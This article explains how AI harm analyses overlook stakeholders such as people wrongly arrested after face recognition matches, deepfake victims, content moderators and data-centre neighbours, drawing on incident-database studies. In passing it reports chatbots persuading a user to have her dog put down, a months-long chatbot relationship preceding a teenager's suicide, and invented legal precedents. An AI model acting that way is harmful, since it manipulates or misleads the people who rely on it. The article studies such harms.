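# Identifying overlooked stakeholders in AI harm analysis

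## Who counts as a stakeholder in an AI system?

A stakeholder in an AI system is a person, group or organisation that affects the system or is affected by it. A harm analysis lists who the system may hurt, how, how badly, and what to do about it. Companies, public agencies and researchers carry out these analyses before deploying a system, and sometimes afterwards. Users are the obvious stakeholders, but many people who never use the system also have a stake in it, and an analysis can find harms to them only if someone thinks to include them.

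Robert Williams, a father of two from Farmington Hills, Michigan, is one such stakeholder. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested him outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for thirty hours in an overcrowded cell. The American Civil Liberties Union, a US civil-rights group whose lawyers later represented him, gives its account of the case in *Williams v. City of Detroit*. The case began in 2018, when a thief took several watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Police sent a blurry still from the surveillance video to the Michigan State Police, who ran it through face recognition software. The search returned an expired driver's licence photo of Williams as a possible match. Police then put his photo in a line-up and showed it to a loss-prevention contractor who had not been in the shop on the day of the theft and knew the thief only from the same poor footage.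 A detective applied for an arrest warrant and left out the facts that would have shown a magistrate how weak the evidence was.

Williams had never used the software, and his only connection to it was an old photo in a database. His was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest resulting from a false face recognition match. By June 2026, there had been over a dozen such cases in recent years, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*.

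### How a missing person drops out of the analysis

A harm analysis usually has five steps. First, the analysts set the scope by specifying the system, its purpose and who will use it. Next, they list the people with a stake in it. For each person, they write down the harms the system could cause, meaning real setbacks in that person's life, such as lost liberty, income, health or reputation. They rate how severe each harm would be. Then they choose remedies, usually starting with the worst harms.

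Each step uses the results of the one before. Suppose a police department had analysed its face searches in 2018 and listed only detectives, the technicians who run the searches, and shopkeepers who report thefts as stakeholders. False matches would certainly have come up, since nobody thinks the software is perfect. But a false match wastes a detective's afternoon and leaves a shopkeeper's thief at large, so the analysts would have rated the harm as modest and chosen modest remedies, perhaps sharper images or a faster way to discard bad results.

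If the stakeholder list also includes the people whose licence photos are in the database, the analysis has to consider that the same false match could lead to an innocent person's arrest. The severity rating then rises sharply, and the sensible remedy becomes a rule that police may not arrest anyone on a match without independent evidence.

In the shorter version, the analysts knew about the error but missed the person it would affect. The later steps could not have corrected this, because analysts rate the severity only of harms they have already listed and propose remedies only for harms they have already rated.

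Detroit arrived at a longer list of stakeholders through a lawsuit, which Williams filed in April 2021 and the parties settled in June 2024. Police must now have independent and reliable evidence to support a match before they make an arrest, and officers must be trained on the technology's dangers. The city must also audit every case since 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain a warrant. *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024) reported that the city also agreed to pay Williams $300,000. A person left off the list can get back onto it through a court, a complaint or a newspaper, but only after the harm, and in this case more than four years after it.

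Identifying people as stakeholders does not guarantee that they will be protected. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024 after a face recognition match, and prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let his suit against the detective proceed. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The complaint also describes a department policy of treating a match only as an investigative lead. If the complaint is right, someone in Florence had foreseen the harm and written a rule to prevent it, but the rule did not prevent this arrest.

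### Harms and "impacts"

Organisations often document their harm analysis in an *impact assessment*, which a company rule, a technical standard or a law may require. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), Metcalf, Moss and colleagues argue that impacts are different from harms. An impact is a measure that stands in for a harm in somebody's life, and that both the assessors and the body holding them to account can work with.

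Their clearest illustration comes from environmental assessment. Assessors estimate the level of a pollutant in a body of water with and without a proposed project, and the difference is the impact. They do not measure the harms, which are the illnesses, the inedible crops and the river that people no longer enjoy.

For face recognition, a natural impact to measure would be the gap between two demographic groups' false match rates. This measure is useful because engineers can try to shrink the gap and a regulator can set a limit on it. But it doesn't capture the harm to someone who spends thirty hours in a cell after a false match, and a police department could narrow the gap considerably without ever checking a match before an arrest.

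Metcalf and colleagues also describe a case where the gap between impact and harm was much wider. In 2018 Facebook and the consulting firm Business for Social Responsibility assessed the company's effect on human rights in Myanmar, where critics accused it of a "key role" in a conflict that drove 650,000 Rohingya refugees into Bangladesh. The assessors went through a list of rights. Under the right to security, for instance, they recorded that accounts spreading hate speech or inciting violence might stay online. But they did not mention the refugee crisis, which left the refugees themselves out of the assessment. Together with public pressure, the assessment did lead Facebook to remove a number of pages and accounts linked to the Myanmar military, including that of its commander-in-chief.

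Analysts can overlook a person by leaving her off the list of stakeholders, or by listing her and then choosing a measure that does not capture her injury. Metcalf and colleagues think the people who suffer most are the most likely to be overlooked and also have the least power over the process. They take that pattern from research on environmental racism, so for algorithms it is more a well-founded expectation than a measured result.

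### Direct and indirect stakeholders

The usual terms for stakeholders other than users come from Value Sensitive Design, a design method that the computer scientist Batya Friedman and others have developed since the mid-1990s. Its practitioners first identify the stakeholders, then the benefits and harms to each group, and then the values at stake, such as privacy or fairness.

Friedman, Kahn and Borning, in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, define direct stakeholders as the individuals or organisations who interact with a computer system or its output. Indirect stakeholders are all the other parties affected by the system's use. Because the first definition includes output, a magistrate who reads a printed match report is a direct stakeholder, even if she has never logged in to the system. In their standard example of neglect, designers of computerised medical records considered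 insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses, but gave too little thought to patients' privacy.

The definition of indirect stakeholders has loosened over time. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) defines them as people who "never or rarely" interact with the system as end-users, which can include a patient who looks up one test result a year. The survey also extends the analysis beyond individuals and groups to institutions and whole societies.

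"Direct" and "indirect" describe roles, and one person can hold several. Friedman and colleagues give the example of UrbanSim, a simulation that urban planners use to compare transport and land-use plans. A planner who lives in the region is a direct stakeholder when she uses the simulation and an indirect one as a resident affected by the resulting plans. A Detroit detective with a Michigan driving licence was presumably in the same position, because the database he searched could return his own face.

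Stakeholder roles also change with circumstances. *Methods*, a teaching chapter on the method, gives the example of a health record system that patients cannot open. A doctor who falls ill goes from being a direct stakeholder to an indirect one. If the designers then give patients access, the patients become direct stakeholders while their families stay indirect. A stakeholder list therefore applies to one design in one setting, and a team that ships a new feature may need a new list.

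A stakeholder's role is also distinct from their power. Friedman and colleagues give the example of assembly-line workers, who may interact with a system all day but have no say in how their employer uses it.

The word "stakeholder" has a wide and a narrow sense. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) traces both to organisational theory, where Freeman introduced the term in 1984. The wide sense covers anyone who can affect a firm's purpose or be affected by it, while the narrow sense covers only those whose support the firm needs to exist. Williams is a stakeholder only in the wide sense, since a police face search works without his support. Engineering standards fall somewhere in between. *So who is impacted anyway* (Müller, Hussain and Grundy, 2022) quotes one that calls for identifying everyone with a "legitimate interest" in a system, and notes that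 the standard never defines a legitimate interest. A harm analysis needs the wide sense, because only that sense includes people simply because the system might harm them.

### Rival terms, tested on a job applicant

Several other pairs of terms are in use, and they draw different distinctions. Müller and colleagues, who interviewed software professionals about the subject, define an indirect stakeholder as someone who feels the effects of a system without personally running or using it. Ajmani and colleagues distinguish primary stakeholders, whom a system clearly and directly affects, from secondary stakeholders, who influence AI systems and are influenced by them, but whose relationship to them is less clear. A simpler pair, interacting and non-interacting, depends only on whether the person has any exchange with the system.

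A job applicant's case shows how these differ. She uploads her CV to an employer's website, and software scores it against the job description. A recruiter opens the twenty best-scoring CVs, hers is not among them, and she receives a standard rejection.

Under the original Value Sensitive Design definition, whether the job applicant is a direct or indirect stakeholder depends on what counts as part of the system. If the upload page does, she interacts with the system and is a direct stakeholder. If the system is only the scoring software, the recruiter is the direct stakeholder and she is an indirect one. The rejection is ambiguous in the same way, because it could be the system's output or just a letter from the recruiter. The 2017 wording suggests she is an indirect stakeholder, since she is hardly an end-user of the scoring software. The test of Müller and colleagues suggests the same,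 unless filling in a web form counts as use.

For Ajmani and colleagues she would be primary. They count parents as primary stakeholders of the algorithms that child welfare agencies use, and she stands in much the same relation to the hiring software. (Their formal definition is less clear. It makes the lack of a "direct contract" with the AI system a mark of secondary stakeholders, and neither the parents nor the applicant would seem to have one.)

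| Terms | What the test turns on | Job applicant | Robert Williams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct and indirect, as Friedman and colleagues define them | Interaction with the system or its output | Direct if the upload page belongs to the system, otherwise indirect | Indirect |
| Indirect, as Müller and colleagues define it | Operating or using the system | Probably indirect | Indirect |
| Primary and secondary, as Ajmani and colleagues define them | A clear and direct effect on the person | Primary | Primary |
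| Interacting and non-interacting | Any exchange with the system | Interacting, if the upload counts | Non-interacting |

The choice of label matters little to somebody who is careful to list everyone, but it matters when an organisation turns a label into a rule. A promise to consult "primary stakeholders" covers the applicant, but a promise to consult "direct stakeholders" may leave her out, depending on how an engineer drew the system diagram. "Secondary" and "indirect" are not synonyms either, since Williams is indirect but, on the most natural reading, primary. The secondary stakeholders Ajmani and colleagues have in mind include the Hollywood writers who went on strike over AI and the Reddit moderators who closed more than 8,000 forums in protest at the company's data deals.

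The term *decision subject* avoids the boundary problem. It means a person about whom a system produces a score, match or decision, so both Williams and the applicant are decision subjects regardless of where the system diagram ends. "Data subject", which *Methods* uses for anyone whose data a system collects, is broader. Every driver with a photo in the Michigan database was a data subject, and Williams also became a decision subject when the search returned his picture.

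### Indirect does not mean mild

As used in the definitions, the terms "indirect" and "secondary" don't indicate how badly a stakeholder could be harmed. "Indirect" can mislead because in everyday English an indirect effect is a faint one, and "secondary" is worse because it sounds like a rank.

The harm to indirect stakeholders can range from nothing to months in jail. *Methods* gives the example of a bus commuter who accidentally appears in a street photographer's picture. She is an indirect stakeholder of the camera, and in most cases she loses nothing. McConvey (2026), in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, reported on a woman who spent six months in jail after a false face recognition match. According to her complaint, police in North Dakota treated the match as probable cause without corroborating evidence. She was also an indirect stakeholder, while the officers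 who relied on the match, none of whom were jailed over it, were direct stakeholders.

Friedman and colleagues recognised early on that the category of indirect stakeholders has no clear limit, and conceded that for some designs it probably includes every human being. Their rule of thumb is to give priority to indirect stakeholders whom the system affects strongly, and to large groups whom it affects somewhat. This rightly makes severity a separate judgement from whether someone is a stakeholder.

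### The people on the plaza

One of the method's early studies, though it involved no AI, shows what analysts can learn by asking people other than the users. For *The Watcher and the Watched*, Friedman, Kahn and colleagues (2006) mounted a high-definition camera on top of a university building and pointed it at a public plaza with a fountain. They covered the window of an office below with a 50-inch plasma display showing the same view live. The original question was whether a screen could give office workers some of the psychological benefits of a real window, so the office workers were the people to study. The researchers then asked who else the installation would affect, which brought in the people who walked past the fountain and were shown in the office without knowing it.

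The researchers first surveyed 750 people on the plaza. Most were not troubled by the live display, but 23% were, and 22% thought it violated their privacy. Of those who saw a violation, 72% wanted a law against it, and 36% said that a large sign announcing the camera would not solve the problem. Opinions also depended on where the screen was. While 24% objected to a screen in an office with its own window onto the plaza, 47% objected to one in an apartment half a mile away. Overall, 55% objected to at least one of the seven locations in the survey.

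The researchers then interviewed 120 people in four groups of 30, each with equal numbers of men and women. One group consisted of people on the plaza. Another sat in the office in front of the live display. The other two groups sat in the same office, one with the real window and one with the curtain closed, and had to imagine the display.

Men's answers depended on whether they were watching the live display or being filmed on the plaza. When interviewers asked about showing the plaza live in millions of homes across the globe, none of the men at the display objected, while 40% of the men on the plaza did. Among women, 47% at the display and 50% on the plaza objected. Across all seven locations, the difference between the two groups of men was statistically significant (p = .014), while the women's answers differed little. Men who only imagined the display answered much like the men on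 the plaza, so concern was lower only among men who had the screen in front of them.

A team that tested this display only on male users would have recorded almost no objections. Testing it on women too would have revealed much of the concern without interviewing anyone outside the office, which counts against the idea that only the people at risk can see the harm. The samples were small, with 15 men and 15 women in each group, all on one campus, and nine in ten interviewees were between 18 and 25. Friedman and colleagues accept that their questions steered people towards privacy and may have inflated the level of worry. That weakens the percentages more than the comparison between watchers and watched, since both groups answered the same questions about the seven locations.

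### From roles to identities and other living things

The plaza results also suggest that sorting people by role alone has limits, because men and women in the same chair, looking at the same screen, gave very different answers. Friedman and colleagues searched 1,574 papers on human-computer interaction from 2000 to 2004 and found 32 with empirical findings on privacy, none of which analysed gender.

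Ajmani and colleagues report a broader concern among some later researchers, that a category as large as "indirect stakeholders" leads designers to neglect marginalisation. A *marginalised group* consists of people whom existing social arrangements leave with less power, protection or voice. Researchers who bring critical race theory to computing want designers to treat such groups as key stakeholders, whatever their role. The Detroit case partly supports this concern. "People whose licence photos are in the database" is a correct entry, and it would have been enough to bring Williams into the analysis. But it doesn't distinguish between people at different levels of risk, and according to the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024), Black people are at greater risk of misidentification. An analyst would need to split the entry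 to see that. Value Sensitive Design always allowed for subgroups within each role, so these critics are mostly asking people to use a part of the method they had tended to skip.

The category has also grown beyond human beings. In *Methods*, stakeholders can include salmon, killer whales, rivers and ecosystems, and in some projects historic buildings or sacred mountain tops. *Methods* lists killer whales that suffer from boat noise as bystanders, along with the commuter in the photograph. They fit the definition because the use of the boat affects them and they do not use it. Friedman and colleagues had already recommended advocates for children, or old people with limited cognitive competence, who could not take part themselves. Whales cannot answer a survey on a plaza, so they always need an advocate, and somebody has to decide who that should be.

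## Are the people harmed by AI mostly its users?

Most publicly reported incidents involving generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) harm people who were not using the system. Studies of AI of all kinds disagree on whether the people harmed are mostly users, partly because they seem to define use differently.

Robert Williams's arrest shows that a system can badly hurt someone who never used it, but one case can't show how common that is. To find out, researchers count cases, mostly from three incident databases, which are public collections of reported harms from AI. Members of the public and experts submit cases to the AI Incident Database. People also review the entries in the AIAAIC Repository, which covers "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies". The third database belongs to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy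 countries, and is compiled automatically. It draws on a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

### A hand count of 499 incidents

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) analyses 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC in which a generative system was at fault. For each incident, it records up to two harmed parties, up to two harms, and every failure that contributed. Two of the researchers practised coding together on a random tenth of the cases, coded the rest separately, and discussed disagreements until they reached consensus.

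The researchers counted someone as an interacting stakeholder only if that person dealt with the system directly and intentionally. Under that rule, they distinguished seven types of harmed party.

| Harmed party | Interacts with the system? | Who belongs here |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals beyond the end user | No | Someone whose face appears in a deepfake, a realistic fake image, video or recording |
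| Society | No | A large or scattered public and its institutions |
| Individual end user | Yes | Someone using a chatbot for her own purposes |
| Organisations beyond the end user | No | A magazine that unknowingly receives AI-written submissions |
| Community | No | Visual artists |
| Organisation as end user | Yes | A business that uses the system in its work |
| Developer or deployer | Yes | The company that built or customised the system |

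The rows follow the order of Li and colleagues' bar chart of counts, which apparently runs from the most often harmed party to the least. The bars are not labelled with figures, so the paper reports "most" without a percentage.

The largest category of harm in the paper, with 178 cases, is harm to autonomy, which here mainly means impersonation and the loss of rights over one's work or likeness. In all but one of those cases, the victim was a person or organisation other than the end user. Another 106 cases involved political or economic harm, mostly political manipulation, and all but one of these affected society at large. Only reputational harm tended to fall on people interacting with the system.

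Two of the coding rules warrant some caution. When a report left it unclear whether anyone had suffered, the researchers assumed that someone had. In one case, a chatbot persuaded its user to have her dog put down, and they coded it as though the advice had been wrong. When a case involved more than two harms, they kept the two most severe, judging severity partly by the size of the group affected. Society is always larger than a single user, so this rule pushes the count towards non-users. It probably doesn't explain the whole result, because individuals rank first in the chart, and the rule favours large groups.

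On accountability, Li and colleagues also argue that people who choose to use generative AI enjoy its benefits at little risk to themselves, while people who made no such choice bear most of the harm and miss out on the benefits. The data don't support the claim that they miss out, because incident databases don't record benefits. A woman whose face appears in a deepfake may well use a chatbot at work every day.

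### Hallucinations hurt users, and other users hurt everyone else

Who is harmed depends heavily on what went wrong. When the harmed party was interacting with the system, the most common failure was hallucination, where a system presents false information as fact. Hallucination contributed to 56 of the 499 cases. In one, a Canadian lawyer in a divorce case cited precedents that ChatGPT had invented. She said she had not realised it could do this.

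When AI harmed someone other than the user, the cause was usually how a person had chosen to use the system. Li and colleagues found 198 cases of malicious use, by far the most common failure in their data. These included scams, political fakes and sexual images made without the subject's consent. They found another 80 cases of undisclosed or unwelcome use, in which someone used AI where others expected human work. For instance, several magazines received so many poor AI-written submissions that they closed their online portals.

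Testing can miss malicious uses because the system often works exactly as its makers intended. A developer who tests only how well a voice generator imitates a chief executive will find nothing wrong with a perfect imitation. Li and colleagues conclude that tests of what a model can do mostly address harms to users, and that protecting other people also requires examining how users behave. They describe the link between failures and victims only as a correlation. Some failures harm both users and other people. When a lawyer cites precedents invented by AI, the mistake embarrasses the lawyer and wastes the time of the court and the other side.

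Who is harmed also depends on the kind of output. Systems that produce text accounted for 219 of the cases, and the other 280 involved images, video, audio or a mixture. Hallucination was a common failure in text systems, while malicious use was the most common problem for every other kind of output. A team building a document summariser should therefore expect different victims from a team building a voice cloner.

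### Why did an earlier study find the opposite?

*Decoding Real-World Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024) used language models to classify 639 incident reports covering many kinds of AI. According to Li and colleagues' summary of the study, the vast majority of incidents harmed the person interacting directly with the system, and most of the harm was not malicious.

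Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of system. They cite Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, who examined 35 incidents involving speech generators and found that most of the harm fell on people other than the user. The incidents in the databases have also changed. MIT, using a tracker based on the AI Incident Database, reports a dramatic rise since 2022 in incidents from systems that generate images, voices or video. These now make up around half of all reported incidents, and the share of incidents caused intentionally rose every year from 2021 to 2025. A study published in 2024 could have captured only part of that shift.

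But system type is probably not the whole explanation. Some of the best-known harms from older kinds of AI also fell on people who were not operating the system, such as Williams and the thousands of families whom a risk system wrongly marked as fraudsters in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. If the vast majority of the 639 incidents hurt people who were interacting with the system, either cases like these were rare in the sample or the coders counted them as interaction.

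The share of harmed people who count as users quite plausibly depends on how "user" is defined. A family that files a benefits claim interacts with the system that scores the claim, and so, in a weak sense, does a pedestrian who walks past a face recognition camera. Li and colleagues require the interaction to be direct and intentional, which excludes the pedestrian and probably the family. A looser definition would include both and would reclassify many decision subjects as users, even though the incidents would be the same.

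The study's best-known figure is easy to misread. In *Beyond Templates*, De Miguel Velazquez (2025) summarizes her earlier work as showing that 69% of real-world AI harms occur in human-AI interactions. That figure describes where harms arise, not who suffers them. When a fraudster uses AI to clone a voice and trick a pensioner, the harm arises from the fraudster's interaction with the system, but the pensioner loses her savings. Li and colleagues also place malicious use mostly at this level of human interaction, so the 69% is compatible with their finding that most victims are not users.

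The use of language models as coders is a less likely cause of the disagreement. To compare incidents with company filings, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, had two models label who was harmed in a sample of incidents. The models agreed well, with a kappa between 0.76 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. MIT also reports that its classifier agrees with a consensus of experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. But Allmendinger and colleagues used models from 2026, which are much stronger than any available for a 2024 study, and two models can agree perfectly while applying a definition that does not separate users from decision subjects. Coding the 639 reports again by hand, under Li and colleagues' definition, would show how much of the disagreement is real.

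### Users, "vulnerable groups" and missing subjects

*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) analyses 816 annotations of AIAAIC incidents that experts made in March and April 2024. The annotations assign harms to nine groups: artists and content creators, business, the general public, government, investors, subjects, users, vulnerable groups and workers. Users and vulnerable groups came up most often. The experts recorded harms to human rights and civil liberties 40 times for vulnerable groups and 39 times for users. They recorded physical harm 22 times for vulnerable groups and 14 times for users, and harms to autonomy 29 times for users, 15 times for artists and content creators and 5 times for workers.

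The groups overlap, so this does not show that the 2024 study is right. If an algorithm cuts a disabled man's benefits, he belongs to a vulnerable group whether or not he used the system. More than one expert could also annotate the same incident, so the 816 annotations do not represent 816 separate incidents.

The oddest result is that "subjects" scored zero or close to it in almost every category. If the term means something like decision subjects, that is hard to believe, because the database covers algorithms and automation as well as chatbots. The annotators may well have put people like Williams under "vulnerable groups" or "users" instead. If so, these people look unharmed under the heading that fits them best.

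Vei and colleagues go on to rank kinds of harm by a score they call AIH. To calculate it, an organisation first puts the groups in order of how serious it considers harm to each, from 1 for the least serious to M for the most. For each kind of harm, the score is then the area under a curve built from the share of records that falls at each rank. The area simplifies to

AIH = (average rank − ½) / M

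so the score is really just the average rank of the victims, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Political and economic harm came top with 0.85, which with nine groups means an average rank of a little over 8.

That result depends heavily on the order in which Vei and colleagues ranked the groups. They gave the general public rank 9 and government rank 8, and political harm falls largely on those two. Under the most favourable order, political harm scores 0.13. They call their order illustrative, tell others to supply their own, and show that swapping a few neighbouring groups hardly changes the ranking of harms. Still, their sample order puts "subjects" at rank 2. An organisation that copied it would have decided that harm to decision subjects is nearly the least serious kind before looking at any cases.

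### Children as users and as targets

Children can be users of AI and also people whose pictures other users misuse. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) coded 1,331 reported incidents involving people under 18, 1,143 of them from the OECD's monitor. The largest category of harm to individual children was representation, dignity and social identity (475 cases), followed by psychological harm (409), autonomy (135), physical harm and health (85), and privacy (75). Sexualisation and sexual exploitation together made up 447 cases, a third of the collection.

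In 2023, students at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app to turn clothed photographs of female classmates into fake nude images, which then spread through messaging groups. The girls in the pictures had never used the app. Age checks, on-screen warnings and parental controls on the girls' own phones would not have protected them, because all of these act on the user. Jiao and colleagues argue that protection has to come earlier, from limits on what such a tool can generate and from checks that the person in the picture has consented.

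Children can be harmed by their own use of AI as well as by other people's use of it, as happened in Almendralejo. A fourteen-year-old who died by suicide in 2024, after a months-long relationship with a Character.AI chatbot, was a user. Jiao and colleagues point out that such a relationship can be dangerous without any single message breaking a safety rule, so a filter that checks messages one at a time can miss the danger. They also describe a student at a high school near Baltimore whom armed police handcuffed in 2025 after a weapons detection system mistook a bag of crisps for a gun. Like Williams, that student was not the system's user.

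Jiao and colleagues did not code whether the harmed child had interacted with the system, leaving that for future work, so their categories allow only a rough guess. They define sexualisation and sexual exploitation in terms of depictions of minors, so most of those 447 cases probably involve children who were not using the system. They define psychological harm as arising from interaction with AI, so most of those 409 cases probably involve users. If so, neither users nor non-users clearly outnumber the other.

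Even the categorization of incidents is somewhat unreliable. Two researchers coded the incidents, and on a sample of 150 their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.73 for harm categories and 0.67 for failures. An alpha of 1 is perfect agreement, and researchers conventionally want more than 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions. The two agreed even less on which cases to flag as worst-case guesses, with a kappa of 0.58. Jiao and colleagues therefore treat their findings about failures as provisional.

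### What never reaches a database

These studies draw on overlapping databases, so they are not independent, and any gap the databases share will affect all the studies. There is also no agreement on what belongs in such a database. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025.

Slow harms are the clearest gap. Both of Li and colleagues' sources define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC adds that it should be sudden. A teenager who gradually stops seeing friends, or an illustrator whose commissions dwindle over three years, has no such event to report. Li and colleagues found one case of addiction, one of over-reliance and one of job loss among their 499 incidents. Jiao and colleagues found 79 cases of addiction or compulsive use among children alone, but they used a different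 mix of sources and systems, and a codebook designed to look for such cases. The single case that Li and colleagues found is therefore poor evidence that addiction is rare. Li and colleagues suspect that slow harms such as dependence, isolation and weaker critical thinking may fall largely on users.

Publicity also distorts the counts. McGregor observed in the AI Incident Database's founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), that incidents with more reports tend to be more damaging or more sensational. News outlets readily cover a deepfake of a politician, but not a flaw that engineers quietly fix. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 incidents, warns that problems known only inside companies and government bodies are missing or under-represented because those organisations disclose so little. Allmendinger and colleagues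 found that companies themselves report fewer than 2% of incidents.

Jiao and colleagues relied mostly on English-language news, court and regulatory reports, so they probably missed many incidents in places those reports rarely cover. They also note that all their cases reached them through a journalist, litigant, regulator or company, and that none includes a child's own account.

These gaps bias the results in different directions. When someone follows a chatbot's bad medical advice at home, no journalist hears about it, so harm to users is undercounted. Harm to decision subjects is undercounted too, because a rejected job applicant, for example, may not know that software scored her CV. Nobody knows which undercount is larger, so the databases can support the claim that most people harmed by AI are not its users only for reported generative AI incidents, not for AI in general.

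Some conclusions hold even if the sample is unrepresentative. News coverage can make deepfakes look more common than they are, but the people in the reported cases were still harmed, and there are far too many of them to treat as isolated events. A harm analysis for an image, voice or video generator that lists only users will miss the failure most common in the incident reports. The link between malicious use and harm to non-users is also fairly safe, because it rests on an obvious mechanism as well as a count. A fraudster who uses a cloned voice is trying to hurt someone else.

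Teams can't use these databases to calculate how to divide their attention between users and everyone else. They also can't take a lack of reported incidents as reassurance, especially for systems that score or filter people without their knowledge, because the people harmed often have no way to find out and so can't report it.

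## Which groups beyond users are often left out?

AI can harm people who never use it. The harm can come from the data it learns from, the work of preparing that data, the electricity it consumes, or what its users do with its output. Grouping these people by how harm reaches them lets a team look for them without waiting for an incident report. The team can start with its own system and ask whom it could harm in each of these ways.

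Companies mostly judge a product by figures from the product itself and its users. A loss to anyone else usually doesn't change those figures, and sometimes improves them.

| Route | People often left out | A common product metric that would miss their loss |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Authors, artists, people whose records or faces are in the data | Scores on standard tests, which tend to rise with more data whether or not anyone agreed to supply it |
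| Labour | Annotators and content moderators | Items labelled per hour |
| Resources | Residents near data centres and their power plants | Electricity per answer, which is the same wherever the power plant stands |
| Output about someone | People whom a chatbot describes falsely | Average accuracy, which barely moves if every answer about one person is wrong |
| Output sent to someone | Editors, teachers, volunteer moderators | Time the writer saves |
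| Another person's decision | Patients, tenants, relatives | How often staff follow the software's recommendation |
| Testing before release | Outside organisations whose systems a model enters | Share of test tasks the model completes |

A company could measure any of these losses, but it would have to collect data from people who don't use its product. Most of those people also have no easy way to complain, for reasons that depend on how the harm reaches them.

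### Authors whose books become training data

Of the 499 generative AI incidents that Li and colleagues coded, 86 involved problematic data collection or use, such as gathering people's work without giving them a chance to refuse. Only malicious use was more common. The true number is probably higher, because companies aren't required to report problems in how they gather data.

The best-documented case is *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by authors whose books the AI developer Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that training a model on books was lawful but building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. That September Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books.

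The money compensated authors for piracy, not for the use of their books in training. Authors had no claim to it if Anthropic had bought and scanned their books, or if they had not registered their copyright with the US government in time. All of them had lost the chance to refuse the use of their work or charge for it, and they may now have to compete with a model trained on it.

Authors have no contract with the developer and often can't tell whether their books are in the data, so a lawsuit is usually their only recourse. Li and colleagues call this kind of remedy indirect and inefficient, and argue that it gives developers little incentive to consider such people beforehand. A $1.5 billion settlement does create some incentive, but mainly to buy books legally, which developers can do without asking the authors.

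People whose faces or medical records end up in training data are usually in a weaker legal position than authors. They rarely own copyright in the photos or records, so they have to rely on privacy law, which varies a great deal between countries.

### Annotators and content moderators

Developers also need people to label data and screen out disturbing material. Ajmani and colleagues interviewed one such worker, a commercial content moderator they call Fiona. When she applied, the company told her the job might be slightly challenging and showed her some samples. She then had to moderate gruesome video of the war in her home country. She described nightmares, insomnia and suicidal thoughts among the moderators, and said they never had a chance to talk to anyone about it.

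Fiona had formally agreed to the work by signing a contract, but she could not withdraw her agreement when the work turned out to be much worse than the samples. She also did not realise that she was helping to train an AI system, so she had no reason to complain to its developer.

Another interviewee, Falen, uses her clinical expertise to annotate therapy sessions for a mental health AI company. Some of those sessions are severe too, but she can turn one down and get a less taxing one. She was happy with her job. The option to refuse is an obvious possible reason for the difference, though two interviews aren't enough to confirm it. Offering that option would be cheap for other employers. Falen's expertise is also hard to replace, which probably gives her more bargaining power than a refugee moderator has.

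People who label data can also face losses other than psychological injury. Katie labelled data on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where workers earn small sums for short tasks. While tagging photos of border crossings one day, she realised that her work could serve a purpose she disagreed with. She said most workers click through the consent documents for such tasks, which can be long, because they lose money while they read.

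### The neighbours of a data centre

xAI, now part of SpaceX, trains its chatbot Grok at Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The local grid couldn't supply enough power as fast as the company wanted, so it brought in portable gas turbines and put them just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. By July 2026 state regulators had counted 69 of them, according to Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*.

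Gaffney visited Taylor Logsdon, who bought a house nearby about eleven years earlier. The turbines drone constantly, a $7 million sound wall does little to muffle them, and Logsdon's children say the noise keeps them up at night. She doubts the family could afford a home elsewhere. Her husband's landscaping job pays $21 an hour, and their mortgage is roughly $500 a month.

*Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers* (2026), a review, found no study that compared people's health with their exposure to data centre noise. It extrapolates from research on industrial noise, which links low-frequency hums to annoyance and, with weaker evidence, to disturbed sleep. Overall decibel ratings don't capture those effects well, so a site could plausibly meet a decibel limit and still keep children awake.

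The evidence on air pollution is much stronger. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses hourly satellite readings of nitrogen dioxide, a gas that irritates the lungs. It compares the level within 5 km of the turbines with the level in similar areas 10 to 20 km away, and then compares that difference in 2026 with the difference on the same days and hours in the two previous years. For April to July, the difference grew by about half of the area's earlier average nitrogen dioxide level. No other rise among 656 US urban locations was as unusual in any year since 2020.

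The turbines are almost certainly the cause. The rise grew as the fleet grew, and the extra gas followed the wind. Two other power plants stand within 15 km, but they would have needed to emit about 75 times as much as they did to cause the rise. The satellites measure the whole column of lower air, not just the air people breathe at ground level. A ground monitor would be a useful check, but the hotspot has no regulatory monitor for nitrogen dioxide. The two nearest recently active ones are 25 and 28 km away.

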